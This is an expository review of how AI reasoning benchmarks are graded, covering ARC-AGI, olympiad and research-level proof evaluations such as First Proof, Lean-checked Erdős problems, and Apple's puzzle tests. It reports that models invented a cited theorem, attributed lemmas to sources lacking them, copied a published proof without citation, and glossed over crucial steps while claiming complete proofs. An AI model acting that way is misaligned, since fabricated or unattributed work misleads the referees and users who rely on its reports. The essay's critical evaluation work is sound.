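*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from a system that evolves candidate programs. It solved 3 of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2. With a larger search budget, it found more programs that fitted the demonstrations but solved no more tasks. Many rules can fit a few examples, as the doubling rule fits the first five circles, and the extra programs implemented wrong ones.

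No benchmark fully resists search, so the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, also reports what each score cost. In late 2024, a preview of o3 scored 76% on the first version at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000. Since ARC-AGI-2 came out, the foundation has published an efficiency figure with every result, starting with cost because it allows the most direct comparison between people and machines. The news site The Decoder quotes the foundation: "Intelligence is about finding the solution efficiently, not exhaustively." By the foundation's figures, a human panel solved every task in the second version for about $17 each, while o3 on its low setting solved 4% at about $200 per task.

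A high cost may be a sign of exhaustive search, but a low cost does not rule it out. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network that uses an evolutionary method to search for short rules. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks for $0.000035 each. Simple search is very cheap to run on an ordinary processor, while a large language model is expensive to run even when it produces a good idea.

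ARC-AGI-2 is now nearly solved. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in this year's competition and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. One highly ranked system searches for programs, as icecuber's did, but uses a language model to suggest which candidates to try. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, had several copies of an open-weight model write transformation programs, test them and revise the results, and scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard.

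ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and ARC Prize counts every move, including those used for trial and error. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned the games into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track their state.

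Scores on this version depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup, which carries over only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard comparison at 81.2%. The foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

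### Whether brute force should count

A solver can also avoid the intended work by looking something up. In the clearest example, GPT-5.4 Pro used a 2011 preprint to solve a FrontierMath problem, although Epoch AI based that account on a preliminary analysis. The model still had to find a paper that the problem's author had missed, recognise that it applied and carry the argument through. One reader of Epoch AI's post thought this was closer to research than to brute force. That is fair, but the result is weak evidence that the model could have done the work it skipped.

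People who defend search make a similar case. Case and Danger hold that problem-solving is search, as their title puts it. A complete search is sound, and seeing that a problem is small enough for one is a skill. Mathematicians accept such searches, including the one in the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. In one of the Braingle puzzles, the solver has to work out which grades four students received. There are only 24 possible answers, so trying them all is a sensible way to solve it.

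Chollet and colleagues argue that tasks open to brute force give no signal of progress towards general intelligence, because they may reward computing power. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends this objection to the whole format of ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's tasks are all of one narrow type and let a solver try huge numbers of candidates, so a high score need not reflect broad generalisation. Chollet conceded something similar in an interview quoted in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025), saying that crude program iteration could solve ARC at human level, given the right building blocks. Choosing those building blocks takes insight, but that insight may come from the programmer rather than the program.

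Much of the disagreement is about what the score is for. A complete search may be enough for someone who needs the answer to one puzzle, but anyone predicting performance on much larger problems has to know whether the model could have solved the puzzle without it. The brainteaser study gives mixed evidence on this. o3 solved the Sandy and Sue puzzle with algebra once brute force was forbidden, so inability doesn't explain why it had searched before. Across the puzzles, though, models used brute force more often where they also failed to summarise the human solution accurately, which suggests that they often use search when they can't follow the better idea.

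The most natural check is to enlarge the problem. If Sandy and Sue could have up to a trillion dollars, a search would face about 143 billion values of k. Solving the equation would take hardly any more work, because the remainders of powers of ten on division by 13 repeat every six places, so the next solution has twelve digits (Sue has $538,461,538,461). The logic puzzles provide a rough version of this test. Puzzles about liars typically have a few hundred possible answers, and puzzles that involve filling in a two-dimensional grid have around 10¹⁵, yet Braingle's users rated the two kinds about equally hard. Models did worse on the broad family of puzzles with large search spaces. Han and colleagues suggest brute force as one reason, but these puzzles also need longer chains of deduction, and a model that reasons soundly can still make a mistake along the way.

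Removing the code interpreter blocks ordinary calculation as well as any search too long to write out. On the puzzle with eight digits, a model could find the insight about 9 and 7 and still fail because it had to test large numbers for primality by hand. A lower score without code could therefore reflect the loss of either search or calculation, unless the evaluator picks problems whose intended solution needs little arithmetic. The strict brainteaser prompt was meant to avoid this problem by penalising only unnecessary code, but it left the model to decide what was necessary.

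Varying the budget for tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) or for computation is informative when the results follow a clear pattern. Trying more candidates should bring slow gains until the search has covered the space of possible answers, and the o3 preview's 12 extra points for a hundred times the cost seem to fit that pattern. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, by contrast, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the total cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. That is hard to explain by blind trial and error in the game, though the model may still have tried out many plans in its reasoning before each move.

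Part of a model's budget can also go to a hidden search across whole attempts. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort solved 38% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems at least once in ten runs, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved. In MathArena's olympiad test, the model chose each of its four scored attempts from 32 candidate solutions by judging them in a knockout.

Asking for a proof catches answers guessed from small cases, such as 4,048 tiles on problem 6. It would also have stopped o3 from merely asserting that a direct check gave Sandy's and Sue's amounts. But it does not separate search from insight, because a complete search is a proof if the solver shows that it is complete. It also does not penalise heavy calculation. The models earned full marks for paragraphs of algebra about the sunny lines, and Chen's one sentence would have earned full marks too.

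## Right answers with unsound proofs, from olympiads to research mathematics

Many olympiad problems ask for a number and a proof that it is correct, so final-answer grading can give full credit for work that an olympiad judge would mark close to zero. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted how often this happened with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 problems with definite answers. The problems came from the IMO, the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenMathReasoning, a collection of problems from an online forum. Mathematics graduate students with long competition experience compared the models' solutions with the official ones, and three of them reviewed each label in turn.

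| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but the readers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those correct answers, and behind none of the correct answers to IMO problems. An IMO answer is often easier to find than to prove, as in the problem about Turbo the snail, where the answer is three attempts. Nearly all the marks are for the proof.

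A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it, so a single calculation error disqualified it, just as an unproved extrapolation or a circular argument did. The other half of the correct answers were therefore not all guesses. Thirteen is also a small sample, and even a true rate of sound reasoning as high as a quarter could produce none. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions they sampled contain flaws, but this looks like a slip, because in their table 57.7% is the share of correct answers from that source with sound reasoning, which would leave 42% flawed.

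These results are now dated. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 proof problems at school and undergraduate level. The version of DeepSeek R1 released in January 2025 gave acceptable proofs for 14% of them, and the version released that May for 37%. The best model they tested, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 59.5%. The grader was another version of Gemini, which sometimes failed a correct proof for using an unfamiliar theorem. At research level, *IMProofBench* (2025) had each problem's author grade the solutions, and the best model, GPT-5, gave complete ones for 22% of the tasks.

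A year later, the strongest models could write complete olympiad proofs. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on the six problems of the 2026 IMO. A solution earned 7 points if the argument was complete and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. A second model audited each solution, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems. GLM 5.2, a weaker model, averaged 20.7 points out of 42 in its developer's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn's.

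A model that makes an unsound step in a proof may still know the rule it broke. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a small logical language and used a program to locate the first real error in each. Models often made inferences in their proofs that they rejected when shown the same inferences on their own.

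### How First Proof grades a solution

Olympiad graders can rely on an official solution and a marking tradition. In research mathematics, the nearest equivalent to a grader is the journal referee. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, began in February 2026 with ten published problems that anyone could try with AI, without formal grading. For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited thirty referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

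The ten problems came from working mathematicians, who had already solved them in at most eight pages but had not published the solutions. The contributors recorded in advance what was new about their proofs and how long the proofs had taken them. Before the organisers settled on a problem, its contributor tried it on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten. The set is therefore somewhat harder for AI than a random sample of short research problems.

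Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received each problem in a single prompt. The other three were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. These three are harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. Each system had 24 hours for the whole set and no human help. Errors on OpenAI's servers prevented ProofCouncil from producing anything on problem 6, which left 39 solutions to grade.

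The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three specialists, who met at Harvard for two days. Referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgments, and the editors then combined the reports into a single verdict. A solution was essentially flawless if the only complaints were about style. It needed minor revisions if it had a few easily corrected errors, and major revisions if repairing it would take significant work. The editors rejected it if its strategy was not clearly salvageable. The first two verdicts counted as passes.

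Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine handing the error to a mathematician who knew the area. The revision was minor if the referee would trust that person's correction without checking it. The classification therefore depended on how much doubt a gap left, regardless of its length. Under a second rule, a correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations were.

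| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Momus's poor result may be partly due to a software fault, since its developers found signs of timeouts that had corrupted the run.

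On Problem 8, three systems reached the right answer, but none of their proofs passed. Checking only the final answers would not have revealed this. The question was whether a certain symmetry of a combinatorial structure extends to a larger space, and it does. ProofCouncil relied on a claim it presented as known from the literature, but one citation covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on this step and concluded that the claim is probably true but would take substantial work to prove. ChatGPT's solution was pleasant to read until the crucial step, which it covered with a vague paragraph about standard arguments.

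The systems tended to write out the routine steps in meticulous detail and give little detail on the hardest ones. One solution to problem 9 even explains that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. A long, careful-looking proof is therefore no more likely to be correct at its difficult step.

An incomplete answer could also pass. Problem 3 concerns non-negative weights that add up to 1, each switched on independently with probability p. The task is to find every p for which the total weight switched on is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The contributors could prove this inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but they suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for a new family of values. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions.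 ChatGPT tried to prove the inequality for every p up to 1/3 but failed, because it attributed its two main lemmas to sources that do not contain them. A slightly weaker version of one lemma is an open conjecture.

### A new proof, a borrowed proof and an invented theorem

The solution to Problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem concerns a random curve that smooths out while noise shakes it everywhere, and that also gets a push wherever its height is exactly zero. The task was to prove or disprove that this process has at most one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over curves that stays the same as the process runs.

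It does have at most one, but the contributors needed four to five weeks to prove it. They had warned that the classical methods seemed to fail because the push is so irregular. ProofCouncil used a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, to bound the push's total effect. With that bound, it could treat the push as a small disturbance of a simpler process, and a classical argument worked after all. The contributors had used the same lemma in a different way, and ProofCouncil proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than they did. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless, though they thought the exposition could be better.

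ChatGPT also gave what it called a complete proof that the invariant measure is unique. At the step labelled the "key point", it cited a theorem as holding for every starting curve, when the theorem holds only for almost every one. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a second invariant measure concentrated on the exceptional curves. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error. Under final-answer grading, the two systems would have received the same mark.

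The mathematics in problem 2 was correct, but its source was a problem. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he posed a variant in which the band is made of flat triangles and the map into space shortens some edges and lengthens others. The published theorem does not cover such maps, but its method can be adapted. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't know it might need years.

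Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, including the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Moonshot cited two much older papers on Möbius bands but not Schwartz's, an omission that a referee who must be Schwartz called "pretty shocking". ChatGPT cited the paper as background for the second half of its argument but didn't say that the first half came from the paper. Momus openly invoked Schwartz's theorem, but as if it already covered the new maps, and the editors rejected its solution.

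The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution at once if a person had submitted it. Under the grading rule it passed with minor revisions, because the proof was correct. That is a reasonable way to mark correctness, but the pass is evidence that the system could recognise, understand and translate an existing proof, and little evidence of whether it could have invented one. The second half of the solution, a construction with six triangles, did surprise the referees. The borrowing was obvious to people who knew the 2025 paper, but a reader who didn't could easily have taken the whole argument for original work.

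No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which Larry Guth contributed. It concerns maps that take one four-dimensional box onto another without enlarging the area of any surface inside it. The task is to show that if the first box is much too short in one direction, certain products of its side lengths must be large to compensate. ChatGPT began with a "Quoted Theorem", which it attributed to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the result in a few lines. But ChatGPT had invented the theorem, which does not appear in that paper and is essentially the statement it was asked to prove.

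The citation makes the argument circular. Every deduction after the quoted theorem may be valid, so a reader who checks only the logic will find nothing wrong. All three referees, specialists who knew the literature, caught the circularity.

ProofCouncil's attempt at the same problem was much better. Its first half went beyond the existing literature, and it then included a plain statement that the main result had not been proved. The editors rejected it too. Journals have no use for an honest failure, so a scale borrowed from them has no separate grade for one, and bluffing doesn't lower a system's grade.

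### Costs and the third batch

ChatGPT's ten attempts cost $117, and Moonshot's cost $4,799. Both systems used the same model and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil got more for its money, since it passed problems 3 and 5, which ChatGPT had failed. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 was the most expensive, at $951. ChatGPT's attempt at the same problem cost $10, and in it ChatGPT invented a theorem.

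Some of the successes were very cheap. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind problem 6, while ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. This comparison favors the model, because Greene and McCoy also had to discover what was true, whereas ChatGPT started with the statement it had to prove.

These figures leave out the work of the referees, thirty specialists who spent two days checking 39 solutions. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, the Stanford mathematician who conceived the project with Rachel Ward, as saying that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

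The third batch followed in October 2026, with ten new problems whose known proofs ran to at most twelve pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so "minor revisions" would no longer hide a case like problem 2. The organisers also introduced negative marks for wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and a system that submitted nothing got zero. If a correct proof earned 1 and a bad one −1, submitting would raise a system's expected score above zero only when the proof had a better than even chance of being right.

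Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. A harness called MerLean solved four. Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit solutions to five problems and solved three of the other five. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. This implies that ProofCouncil solved seven in that batch, one more than the editors' verdicts show. The difference is probably problem 6, which the server errors had blocked. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* also credits the best system with "six or seven". The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two batches used different problems and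 different scales. The fall in cost is clearer. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888.

The frontier models also cited the literature substantially better than before, but referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions also received negative scores for exposition.

### Proofs checked by Lean

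A proof assistant can check correctness without referees. Lean, the proof assistant most used in work with AI, is a programming language for theorems and proofs. A proof in Lean spells out every inference, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., May 2026) reported that an AI agent writing proofs in Lean had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

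Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, some deep and others merely neglected, so a count of solved ones is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them as the most difficult and interesting. Each is a conjecture written in Lean, and a model must prove or disprove it with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

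In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a program called Comparator decides whether the model has succeeded. Comparator holds a trusted copy of the conjecture and compiles the model's submission separately. It accepts the submission only if the proof establishes the identical statement or its negation, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check when replayed. A model therefore can't succeed by changing the question or adding its own assumptions. The invented theorem from problem 4 would fail here, because a proof can use a cited result only if that result has been proved in Lean.

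In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. It disproved problem 74 with a counterexample for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. In further attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Each successful attempt on those three cost between $363 and $1,384, above the benchmark's limit. All ten attempts on problems 74 and 126 succeeded for less than $300 each, so the official score of 3% was not due to luck, though a larger budget would have raised it. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

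A proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly valid. Epoch AI allows for bugs in Lean but expects false positives to be exceedingly rare. Errors are more likely in the formal statement. Suppose someone formalises the claim that n − 1 is always less than n, and declares n to be a natural number. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The formal claim is then false at n = 0, and Lean will accept a disproof of it, even though the intended claim is true.

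Fifty of the benchmark's statements came from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI had AI write the other 18. At launch, Epoch AI warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain. Bloom has since read each of these 18 statements and compared it with the original problem, which a proof checker cannot do.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics in general. An editor implicitly asks a referee five questions, and a proof assistant can settle only correctness and part of one other. People still have to decide what a problem means before it is proved, and check afterwards that the proof solves the problem in that sense. FrontierMath Erdős gets this order right. Its problem statements were public before anyone had a solution, so nobody could shape a statement to fit a proof.

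OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released in October, presents an internal model's results on open problems in many fields, but much of the checking remained to be done. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof, and noted that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

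Lean can also make a model look weaker than it is. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems and still score nothing because it ran out of money while translating it. Translation is much easier when the library already covers the background. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests models on 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, and by late October four systems had solved all of them in Lean. The cheapest, Claude Sonnet 5.5, spent 56 cents per problem.

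A Lean proof also does not record how anyone found the idea. The kernel checks a line-by-line adaptation of someone else's paper, as in problem 2, the same way it checks a new argument, as in problem 5. It also checks a counterexample, such as the one for problem 74, the same way whether it came from an insight or a long search. To learn how an idea was found, an evaluator needs the reasoning trace. Epoch AI has published some of the transcripts from its own attempts. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. It called these summaries reasoning traces, a label that Leech and colleagues reject as spurious.

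## Apple's puzzle tests and the puzzles that had no solution

If the answer to a puzzle is a list of moves, a short program can check it almost as strictly as Lean checks a proof. The program replays the moves one at a time and stops at the first illegal one. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, used such programs to test reasoning models. It reported that accuracy collapsed to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Some of the puzzles had no solution, and others had solutions too long for the models to write out, but many readers took the result as proof that the models could not reason.

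### Four puzzles that grow

In Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, n red checkers and n blue checkers start on opposite sides of an empty space and must swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. In Blocks World, the solver restacks lettered blocks in a given order. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

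Each puzzle's solution gets longer as n grows, while the rules stay the same. To move n disks in Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. Checker Jumping takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, with their counterparts that answer directly. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt failed if it included even one illegal move.

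On the smallest puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Their chains of thought grew longer with the puzzles until about the point where the models began to fail, then shrank, most sharply in o3-mini, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limit on how far reasoning scales.

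They also extracted the candidate solutions from Claude's chains of thought and ran them through the simulators. On easy puzzles, the model often found the correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. In one printed trace for two disks, it goes through the same three-move solution six times, partly because the goal it had been given seemed to leave out a disk. On medium puzzles it found the correct solution late, and on large ones it didn't find one.

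### River Crossing with six pairs

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began as a joke. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reports that Lawsen admitted the paper was full of errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that what other people took for research was "intended as obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the whole reply because of its errors, but its most serious objection was correct.

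Apple's boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. A three-seat boat can get at most five pairs across, while a four-seat boat can get any number across. Even a perfect solver would therefore have scored zero on every puzzle with six or more pairs. With six pairs, twelve people and a boat can each be on either bank, which makes only 8,192 arrangements, so a short program could have checked them all and caught the error in advance.

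Lawsen adds that the models lost marks for recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model doing so. The simulator accepted only a list of moves, so a model that had recognised that a puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper and dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They present the cut as a refinement rather than the correction of an error, explaining that a four-seat boat becomes the best choice at that size and changes the nature of the puzzle. They also point out that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves and in which Claude typically broke a rule by the fourth.

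The models are responsible for that failure. In one printed trace, Claude fails even with two pairs, because its answer leaves an actor with the wrong agent after the third crossing. Apple's prompt for River Crossing includes a sample answer to show the format, and that sample is a correct solution for two pairs, so Claude could have copied it.

Not every reasoning model had this weakness. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases and giving it ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with a two-seat boat, and it reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. The four-seat result is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple routine works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across.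 Everyone stays with their own agent, and the routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The model struggled most with five pairs and a three-seat boat, the largest solvable case for a boat that size, where very few sequences of crossings work.

### Output limits and Tower of Hanoi

Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of output tokens. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. The last column gives the chance of listing every move correctly if each move independently has a 99.9% chance of being right.

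| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

No model could list the moves for 13 disks within the limit of 64,000 tokens, even with a correct method. The list for 12 disks fits once but not twice, and Apple's prompt told the models to write out the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. The revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks.

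None of this explains the failures at seven and eight disks, where a full list of moves takes less than a twentieth of the limit. The first version of Lawsen's reply tried to explain them by wrongly assuming that a model had to write out the whole list so far after every move. The total would then grow with the square of the number of moves and reach the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. After commenters pointed out that the models don't work this way, Lawsen corrected the section, along with a confusion between five and ten tokens per move, and conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which used only Tower of Hanoi to avoid unsolvable puzzles, still repeats the withdrawn claim that the token count grows quadratically.

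Lawsen then argued that the models were stopping early to limit length. The evidence was a model's output that someone had posted on Twitter: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This could explain unfinished lists and perhaps some of the drop in reasoning length, but it does not explain illegal moves. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move with eight disks usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves, only about 1,000 tokens into the list.

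Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the length of the answers explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, having trouble with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves, but went back and forth without ever finishing.

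In the same experiment, the single model used fewer tokens per request once the puzzles were too hard for it, much as Apple had found, but the two copies kept using many tokens on puzzles they could not solve. Whether a model cuts its reasoning short therefore depends partly on how the evaluator sets up the task.

### Small errors over many moves

The last column of the table suggests a less dramatic explanation for the collapse. A model that is equally reliable on every move will seem to fail suddenly in Tower of Hanoi, because each new disk roughly doubles the number of moves it could get wrong. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to collapse abruptly. But their formula for Tower of Hanoi with n disks raises the chance of getting one move right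 to the power 2ⁿ − 1. The result falls steeply as disks are added even if the chance per move stays the same, so a sudden drop is poor evidence for pattern matching.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tried to separate execution from planning. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 a ten-disk puzzle and asked for only the first c moves. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help. The prompt also included a rule for choosing which disk to move, which was to write the move number in binary and count from the right to the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models no longer had to plan, but their accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

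Raju and Netrapalli blame attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the earlier text that matters for its next token. They suppose that small errors in attention build up in proportion to the length of the task, and that the model goes wrong when the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions it reduces to

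accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

If such a model is right half the time on 200 moves, it will be right 94% of the time on 100 moves, 16% on 400 and 4% on 800. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy would fall from 94% to 4% over three extra disks without any change in how the model reasons.

This account fits two of Apple's other results. Giving the models the recursive algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not help them, as one would expect if they already knew the method but made mistakes carrying it out. Removing the randomness from the choice of each token did not help either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles with the randomness and none without it. Shojaee and colleagues also found no benefit from supplying an algorithm for Checker Jumping, but this is weaker evidence about execution because their pseudocode is a trial-and-error search that still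 leaves the model to find the solution.

A good fit does not prove that attention is the cause, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switches methods as the numbers get longer, because the formula worked again when they told it which method to use. Something similar may have happened in Apple's test. Models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. The standard solution for 12 disks begins by moving the top ten to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disk solution. A model that used one procedure for both puzzles should have been about as likely to get the first 100 moves right in one as in the other.

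### Whose failures they were

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate a reliable success rate. In a passage The Decoder quotes, Lawrence Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter that even ordinary chatbots have. Shojaee and colleagues answer with the example of a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. They add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

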